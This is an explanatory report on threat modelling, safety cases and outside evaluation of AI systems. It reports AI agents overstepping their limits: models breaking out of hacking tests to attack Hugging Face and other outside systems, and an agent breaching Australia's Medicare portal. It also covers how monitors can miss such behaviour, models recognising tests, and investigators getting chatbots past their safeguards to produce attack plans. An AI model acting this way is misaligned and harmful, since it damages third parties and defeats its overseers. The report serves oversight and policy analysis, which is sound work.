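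The revised explanation changes what the threat model has to cover. Better isolation and clearer instructions would fix most of the problem if the models were only misinformed, but if they are also reckless, the team needs defences that work when isolation fails. In a simulated version of the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour on real systems, but 30% is far too high for a team to leave the model off its list of attackers. The team can list the model without deciding what it intends, just as Microsoft's red team lists ordinary users who cause a failure by accident.

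### When to update the threat model

A yearly review would have been too slow for any of these cases. The table extends to AI models Kohnfelder and Shostack's reasons for reviewing a threat model sooner.

| Trigger | Question for the team | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | What can this model do that the last one could not? | A research model that OpenAI began training in May or June drove most of the Hugging Face break-in |
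| New tool or data source | What can the model reach now? | The fictional Lyon developer connects its model to a supplier's database |
| New class of attack | Which entries assumed that this could not happen? | Agents in separate tests work together |
| Incident, here or elsewhere | Could it happen to us? | Anthropic searches its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Failed test or refuted assumption | What else relies on the same defence? | Anthropic finds wrong settings in its own test environments, none of which had led to harm outside |

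An incident at another company led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs, and within a day of starting it identified three cases of tests reaching outside systems. The two affected organisations it had contacted by 30 July had not noticed anything.

The search also missed a set of tests that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found the fourth case among them while gathering records for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Version control could make such a search easier. If a team records the assumptions behind every test result and learns in July that one is false, it can list all the results since January that depended on it. It would still need to search the logs for dependencies that nobody wrote down.

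The team should record who approved each change and keep the old versions, since an old explanation can be informative even if wrong. For example, a reader who knows that Anthropic at first mainly blamed the test set-up can see why its early remedies focused on the set-up.

### When a test result expires

A test result for an AI system should expire when the model changes or when the software and instructions around it change. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A reassuring result from ChatGPT is therefore poor evidence about the same model in a research test.

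When the model is a possible attacker, a new model also makes old results out of date, even if the test environment hasn't changed. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment before the incident. Suppose the Lyon developer shows in January that its tier 1 model can't get out of a test environment, then puts a more capable tier 2 model into the same environment in June. The January result is evidence only about the weaker tier 1 model.

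To apply the rule, the team can record the model, environment and defence versions with each result, and have software mark the result as expired when any of them changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar practice for training. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and required a new certification for each one it repaired.

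The main objection is that retesting takes too much staff time. If a full test takes two people ten days and the Lyon developer changes its model every month, retesting takes 240 person-days a year, which is more than one full-time job. Under a strict rule, people are also tempted to call a change minor to avoid retesting. The developer could reduce both problems by deciding in advance which changes require which tests. It might quickly check the internet connection before every run, as Anthropic now recommends, and make a full attempt to break out after each new model or major change to the environment.

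### One entry before and after revision

The following table uses invented details to show how the Lyon developer might revise one entry after OpenAI's disclosure. The scores use the engineering firm's likelihood scale, on which 1 means nobody has shown the attack to work and 4 means it has happened to someone else.

| Part of the entry | Version 12, 3 March 2026 | Version 13, 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
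| Threat 31 | A hacking test harms an outside system | Unchanged |
| Attacker | An outsider who takes over a test machine | The same outsider, or the model under test, alone or with other copies |
| Assumption | The test environment is isolated | No test machine can contact an outside address |
| Owner | None | Head of testing |
| Refuting observation | None | Any contact with an outside address, or messages between tests that should be separate |
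| Review | Once a year | The on-call engineer stops the tests. The owner reviews the entry within two days and approves any restart |
| Likelihood × impact | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Test result | January: outside testers fail to get in | Expired. A test of whether the model can get out is due by 10 August |
| Residual risk | Head of research accepts for a year | Nobody has accepted it, so hacking tests remain paused |

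The January test was sound, but it covered only attempts to get into the environment, and nobody had asked whether the model could get out.

### What the developers said they changed

OpenAI says it has strengthened the isolation of its research systems and restricted their internet access. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, adds that the company paused some of its most advanced work and that its largest planned training run was still on hold in August.

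The escalation rules are the most relevant to the failure in May, when people saw the problem but the information did not reach those who could act on it. Better isolation alone would not have fixed that communication problem.

Anthropic paused its hacking tests and introduced a monitor that can block an action, end the test and alert a person. It asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and tell the model which systems it may attack. It has also added pre-release tests based on the incidents, after finding that its earlier tests gave no warning of behaviour this serious.

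Both companies tried their new monitors on the old incidents. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic says that its blocking monitor reliably catches the behaviour in its incidents, but that another new monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident. These results are encouraging but limited, because the developers knew what they were looking for and OpenAI had tuned its monitor with hindsight.

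### What reached the authorities

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. They argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one for future incidents.

The Act's definition of a "serious incident", quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), leaves room for doubt. The incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model that copies a company's passwords but leaves its systems running does not clearly fit any of these. The signs at OpenAI in May probably would not have met the definition either, although a report then might have led other developers to check their tests two months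 earlier.

The same uncertainty appears in a later case, in which OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, as a Commission spokesperson confirms in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Informal contact may be quicker, but a formal report has to set out the facts and any corrective measures, which the Office can later compare with the developer's threat model. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so developers have less to fear from filing one than they might think.

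The Australian government waited much longer to learn of an incident in its own systems. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a government website for health data, and reached both public and non-public files. The government learned of it only in September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). He also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well as at OpenAI.

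Officials said the agent had been working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Anthropic considers its models unlikely to behave this way unless told to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare case involved another company's agent, but it is a good reason not to limit an entry like Threat 31 to hacking tests.

The Lyon developer's revised entry also does not say who would warn the owner of a system that the model had entered. The threat model should name that person and set a deadline for the warning, whether or not the law requires a report. Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to reach the three affected organisations three days after identifying its first cases. Even that delay would give an intruder three more days to use stolen passwords, so a deadline of 24 hours would be reasonable.

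## Full and redacted reports: California's law and METR's review of Anthropic

In this invented example, the Lyon developer runs its overdue test in August and finds that its model can escape the test environment. The engineers need the exact route so they can close it. A regulator needs to know that the defence failed and what happens next. An attacker could use the engineers' version as instructions, so the company writes up the result in three versions.

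| Reader | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Engineers | The model got out through the software-update server in 1 of 500 runs, with the commands it used. Repair due on 1 September |
| Regulator or outside evaluator | The model got out through a supporting service in 1 of 500 runs. Hacking tests stay paused until the repair on 1 September |
| Public | A containment test failed, and hacking tests are paused. The company has withheld the route because it is still open |

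The public version is short but fair, because readers can tell what kind of fact is missing and why. If the company had deleted the failed test altogether, the public would have read a more reassuring account than the regulator did, and only someone with both versions could have noticed. California has tried to address this with rules for redaction. Anthropic has let an outside evaluator, METR, read the fuller version and publish an opinion.

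### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers "frontier developers", who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. "Large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million, have heavier duties.

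The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. EchoLeak, which exposed companies' mail, would be far outside this definition.

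| What a large frontier developer produces | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework, on how it manages catastrophic risk | Public | Reviewed every year. Material changes go online within 30 days, with reasons |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | Public | By the time of release |
| Summary of risk assessments for models used inside the company | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
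| Report of a critical safety incident | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Many of the break-ins of 2026 would probably not count as critical safety incidents, because the definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It does not require such harm when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

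The framework must explain how the developer sets danger thresholds, chooses defences, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using models internally. Because the framework describes methods, a developer could meet the requirement without publishing any specific threat or weakness.

The law requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the defences against them, and to summarise in their transparency reports the extent to which "third-party evaluators" took part. It does not define these evaluators, set conditions for their independence or require developers to hire any. A developer could satisfy the reporting requirement by truthfully stating that no third party had evaluated its model.

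### The redaction rule

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* mentions most of these grounds in its summary of the framework duty. In the published version, the developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the grounds for redaction allow, and it must keep the removed text for five years.

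The duty to explain is the most useful part of this rule. It helps readers distinguish the removal of a detail, such as a server's name, from the removal of something that might change their minds, such as a test's results, even when the stated reason for both is security.

The weakness of California's law is that nobody has to read the full version. Unlike the EU's AI Office, which receives almost everything in full, California gets summaries and incident reports, and the developer keeps the removed passages. The Attorney General, who alone can enforce the law, might obtain them in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect wrongdoing. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A redaction that reversed a document's meaning might break that rule, but an outsider would struggle to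 detect it.

The rule also applies only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" as well as its older Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing severe risks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, that the compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

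Anthropic has therefore separated its compliance paper from its working policy, and according to Calvin, the compliance paper commits the company to less. Supporters of separation seldom mention this drawback. The fuller argument about risk is in Anthropic's Risk Reports, and California's redaction rule may not cover those if the company publishes them under its own policy.

### New York, and the federal question

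New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the Californian law closely but is stricter in places. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, compared with California's 15 days from discovery. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

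Congress could override both laws but had not done so by late October 2026, when Mowshowitz was still discussing federal bills as proposals. One of those bills would have displaced much state law.

### What METR was asked, and what it could see

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. It covers February to July and runs to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals. In the report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

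The public version of Anthropic's Risk Report leaves some material out, but METR read the internal version of the misalignment section and judged whether its argument held. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the exercise "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the report, without free access to Anthropic's systems and without testing its claims on the models.

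The best guess of METR's reviewers was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

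A reader who sees only "METR agrees that the risk is low" will miss most of this. A bridge inspector might find the engineer's calculations poor but still approve the bridge because only bicycles use it. That approval would no longer hold if lorries started using the bridge.

After reading examples that are missing from the public report, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions therefore made the public report more reassuring than the internal one, at least on this point. Anthropic may have had good reasons to remove the examples, since describing what a monitor misses helps anyone who wants to evade it. But the company could still have told readers that the withheld examples lowered confidence in the monitoring.

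Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed no conclusions before publication and made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Allowing such severe criticism to be published is evidence in Anthropic's favour. But a veto right still weakens a series of reviews, because readers can't tell whether they are seeing all of them.

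METR had made a similar judgement in the spring, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research (METR, 2026). That part argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. Its evidence included a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample and question wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests.

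Anthropic responded that time by planning changes to the public report. METR updated its review to match, but published both versions and recommended the original, which describes the report as METR first received it. This is good practice, because readers who saw only the corrected report and a mild review would not learn about the error.

### Claim, argument, evidence and known weaknesses

METR was reviewing what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators and railways used safety cases long before AI developers did. A safety case has to go beyond a threat model's list of defences and convince a sceptical reader that they are enough.

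An assurance document needs a claim precise enough to be wrong, an argument for why the evidence would support the claim, the evidence itself, and the known weaknesses. People most often leave out the argument. "We ran 10,000 tests and found no problem" is evidence, but readers also need to know why those tests would have revealed a problem if there were one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) follows this structure. Its misalignment section makes eight numbered claims and then lists limitations. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that the models are very unlikely to have badly wrong aims that affect most of what they do and that nobody has noticed. The table breaks this claim into its parts.

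| Part | Claim 3 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Such misalignment is "very unlikely" |
| Evidence | Experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment |
| Argument | Each line of evidence makes the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they support "very unlikely" |
| Known weaknesses | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale |

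The claim is stronger than any one of the four lines of evidence supports alone, so it matters how they combine. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each line of evidence halves the odds. After four halvings the odds are 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%, and "very unlikely" would be a fair description.

That calculation assumes the four lines are independent, and Anthropic's own list of weaknesses gives a reason to doubt this. A model that recognises a test may behave well during it and differently elsewhere. This would undermine the alignment assessment, and probably also much of the experience with earlier models, since they were assessed with tests too. If both lines are discounted, only two halvings remain and the probability is about 6%, four times as high. The figures are invented, but discounting lines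 would raise the probability whatever figures were used. The 300 attack attempts based on only 12 ideas raised the same problem.

Claim 3 is therefore well structured but less well supported. The claim is clear, and Anthropic states the weaknesses openly. But a sceptical reader would want a calculation, or at least a paragraph, on how far "very unlikely" still holds if the weakness about recognising tests turns out to be serious.

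METR's own reason for calling the risk low is closest to Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Capabilities are easier to test than aims, but this part of the case goes out of date soonest because each more capable model weakens it. Good evidence about a model's aims might still apply to later models. A developer that relies on Claim 1 would have to revisit its safety case with every new model.

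Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient", takes up about two pages. No list of threats can be proved complete. The developers who left their own models off the list of attackers learned this in July. The claim would be more useful if it included who looked for missing threats, how long they looked, and which recent incidents they checked against the list. Anthropic also includes a review of the assessment that was done by its own model, Claude. Claude may well catch mistakes in the reasoning, but its review is weak evidence about whether Claude itself is misaligned.

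In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders should spend their time checking safety cases. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would resist human control. Cotra thinks evaluators should instead work like scientists, by forming hypotheses, looking for new evidence and publishing it.

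Cotra is right that a tidy structure can hide a lack of evidence. But a contents list was enough to take Claim 3 apart and show that it would be worth collecting evidence on how often the models recognise tests. The format is worth keeping for that reason, provided nobody treats a completed example as proof.

### More access and more redaction

Five days before METR's review appeared, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It would instead give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in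 Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some findings.

The first large result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

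In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers who want to judge whether they did have to rely on the evidence Anthropic left unredacted.

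Redactions had removed much less from earlier reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the full and redacted versions and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that were missing from the public text and judged the redactions against four criteria. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text notes it.

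Redaction removed nothing from the October review, which drew on a single document, but it removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment, which drew on far more. This is roughly what one should expect, because an evaluator who sees more confidential material bases more of the argument on it. Deeper access therefore makes the conclusion better founded but harder for anyone else to check.

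As a partial remedy, METR negotiated terms that always let it disclose that Anthropic used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on what was removed. The November assessment also has a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. This is better than California's rule in one respect, because METR, rather than the company that made the redactions, says what is missing.

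Anthropic's reason has some merit, because publishing a detailed account of how a company automates its research could help competitors do the same and so increase the risk that METR was there to assess. But a commercial secret is different from an open security hole, since a government office or a second evaluator could read it without passing it to a competitor. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second reader more valuable. Cotra makes the related point that published evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators as well as the company.

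### Whether evaluators should need a licence

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

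METR's published work partly answers the charge that it is too friendly. A captured evaluator is unlikely to have written "far from adequate" or pointed out a miscounted survey answer. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR's access still depends on the company it assesses. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Six people working at borrowed desks on the company's machines are at least somewhat operationally dependent on it.

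On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that AI evaluators would need no licence under the draft, so unlike accountants they would have none to lose. It also reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the Frontier Act, the main bill before Congress. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override.

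The case for licensing evaluators is that a developer otherwise chooses its own evaluator and can replace one whose findings it dislikes. A licensing body could set rules on conflicts of interest, require evaluators to report how much time and access they had, and remove those who hid a bad result.

However, a slow or expensive licence would make qualified evaluators even scarcer. It is also unclear what a licensing exam would test. If Cotra is right that the field has no settled methods, licensing people for following today's methods might fix those methods in place while they are still poor. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, but those tests have to be developed before anyone can be licensed to run them.

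These objections apply mostly to a licence that certifies technical skill. Rules on independence, secure handling of documents and disclosure of redactions do not need a mature science, and the EU's Code of Practice already sets some conditions for external evaluators without requiring a licence. A register of evaluators who accept such rules would be a sensible start, with tests of competence added once there is agreement on what competence is.

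Under another clause in the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction may matter more than the missing licence. METR's October review could not have met that standard, however independent or well qualified its reviewers were, because they found only that Anthropic had failed to rule out a danger. Under such a law, a developer with a poor safety case would be in a stronger legal position than one whose thorough case had revealed a serious problem.

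Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, according to Mowshowitz. The company told The Next Web that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

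## Tests run by outsiders: the US GAO, the UK AI Security Institute and Cathedral

METR reviewed Anthropic's report by invitation, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Other outsiders test AI systems directly, with or without the developer's help. Three such tests became public between October and December 2026. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly used public chatbots to plan attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had OpenAI models attack a simulated company network. Cathedral, a security start-up, sent AI agents into Anthropic's business systems.

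| | GAO | AISI | Cathedral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Someone planning violence who knows common ways around safeguards | Someone with a leading model and no safeguards | An outsider with AI agents |
| Access | The public products, without the companies' knowledge | Models with cyber safeguards off, and extra access to the network by mistake | Business software that Anthropic buys from other companies |
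| Success criterion | Enough information to plan and carry out an attack | The model compromises the network unaided | The agents reach sensitive internal data |
| Main limit | One run per platform and no control group | Nobody defending the network | The two sides dispute what happened |

### Four chatbots, one run each

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used platforms in April 2026. GAO randomly assigned two of them to a mass-casualty scenario and the other two to a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid. Each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO then checked the information through research,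 surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised on which parts it could safely verify.

Four successful attempts are enough to disprove any claim that these safeguards reliably stop a determined user. They also show that a safeguard can recognise a dangerous request and still fail to prevent the harm. A developer that counts only refusals would have counted all four as successes for the safeguards.

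The tests can't show how often such an attempt would succeed. Even if the four runs were independent attempts on similar systems, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate of about 47%. They also can't be used to rank the platforms. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) confirms that investigators ran the experiment once per platform and did not disclose which platform produced which result. Even with that information, a ranking would mean almost nothing, because it would be based on one run each, in two different scenarios.

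The most serious omission is a control group. GAO's concern is that AI fills gaps in the knowledge of less skilled people, but nobody tried the same task without AI, so the result is consistent with AI helping a little or a great deal. Suppose 40 volunteers had 12 hours each, half with a chatbot and half with only a search engine and a library, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. If nine of the chatbot group produced a workable plan, the chatbots would have added little if eight of the others also did, but a great deal if only one did.

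GAO also had experts to check the plans. A real plotter working alone might not be able to tell a correct instruction from one the chatbot had made up, so a plan that was "viable" in GAO's sense might still have failed for a beginner.

The four companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, keep expanding their safeguards and use several layers of security to catch wrongdoing. All said they had made improvements since the spring. This is plausible, because every developer has updated its models since then, but the companies didn't say whether the same techniques would still work. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, told reporters in November that the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous. The spring tests are weak evidence for that statement because the models have changed. Repeating the four runs on current models would take GAO a few days and would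 test both the companies' claim and Walsh's.

GAO can't order a company to change anything. It wrote the report for Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, and shared its findings with the companies on request. The report is dated 16 October but came out on 18 November.

### A network built to withstand attack

AISI tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. An earlier range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts.

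The new range, Zero Energy, is much harder. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the model to find, but the builders deliberately left none in this one. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

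| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. It said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", a threshold in the company's scheme for cyber capability.

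The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, describes the network as "threat-modelled". This means the builders had considered how someone might attack it, and they had also had experts check their work. Two models still found a way in that the builders had not intended, which shows that a finished threat model and a design review do not prove a system is secure.

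AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, which is one limit on what the results mean for a real company. Disabling the safeguards was the right choice for measuring ability, because they would have hidden it. But the results apply to an attacker who has got past the safeguards, perhaps with a jailbreak or a stolen copy of the model, rather than to public use. They would apply to many more people if a developer published an equally capable model for anyone to download.

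Nobody was defending the network either. In a real company, staff or monitoring software might notice an intruder and cut off access, though this depends partly on working hours. A run of median length that began at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:24 the next morning, so a firm whose security staff work only in the daytime could miss all of it.

The remaining condition was a head start that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes. The result is therefore stronger evidence of what a model can do once it has some access to a network than of whether it can break in from outside. Starting with some access is still realistic, because many real attacks begin with a stolen password, and in the European bank tests the control team sometimes gives the testers a login. If GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, had the same head start, the error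 alone can't explain why the newer models succeeded.

GAO's tests lack that comparison between models. AISI ran an older model on the same network and repeated each test about a dozen times, so readers can be fairly confident that the newer models are better at this. The comparison covers only OpenAI's models so far, although AISI expects to test other developers' models too.

### What other organisations should change

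The NCSC responded on the day of publication with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that the progress of these models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It advises organisations to reassess cyber risk, expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours, as summarised in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

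The main changes to a threat model belong in its description of the attacker. The fictional engineering firm might have assumed that breaking into its network and stealing the tender bids would take a skilled team and cost about $40,000. If that team had a 10% chance of success, the attack would be profitable only if the bids were worth more than $400,000 to the thief. At $168 and the same chance of success, that threshold falls to $1,680. All these figures are invented except the $168, which covers only the model use. The attacker also has to obtain a model without safeguards and avoid getting caught. But even if the attack cost 20 times as much, the threshold would be only $33,600, so a firm that once considered itself too small to be a target should reconsider.

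The firm's likelihood score would not reflect this change because it depends on whether an attack has happened, not on how many people could afford it. So the firm should record skill and cost separately.

AI developers face a similar problem with the EU's Code of Practice. The outside attackers in its Security Goal have budgets of up to €1 million, and even $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. A developer that uses only human testers is therefore testing its defences against a much weaker attacker than that budget could now buy.

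Attackers seen in practice are still less capable than the AISI result might suggest. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited new weaknesses. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to better ones, with red-teaming software written by others. AI made their attacks faster and cheaper but did not give them abilities that a typical attacker lacked.

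The engineering firm could therefore list two attackers. One uses AI to exploit known weaknesses quickly, and the firm should address this attacker first, by updating its software faster. The other finds new routes, as the models did on Zero Energy. Updates help less here, because no update exists for a weakness nobody has reported. The firm would do better to limit what each account can access and have someone watch the network at night. It could also decide now to review the second entry as soon as a freely downloadable model solves a comparable range.

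### Cathedral and Anthropic

Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral in 2026. On 26 October the company disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents exploited third-party software that Anthropic uses for work such as sales and human resources (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

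Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems but had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model parameters. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fullest account of the dispute, drawing on the Washington Post's reading of the draft. It adds that the systems held some business contacts and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed a fix. It found no sign that anyone else had used the same route.

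The two companies disagree about how serious this was. In its draft, Cathedral calls it a warning to American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary office software were enough to endanger one of the most advanced of them. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated what the findings mean for national security. Both have an interest in the answer, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and businesses, and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data.

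Much of the disagreement is about which assets count. If the main asset is the model, as in the security commitment of the EU's Code of Practice, Anthropic's defences held. But a spy would value internal messages about unreleased models, and a list of salaries could help someone choose which employee to bribe. A good threat model for an AI developer would include these assets too. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's request, probably gave the fairest summary of the evidence so far. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem, that managing outside software is hard for every company, and that Anthropic could have done better.

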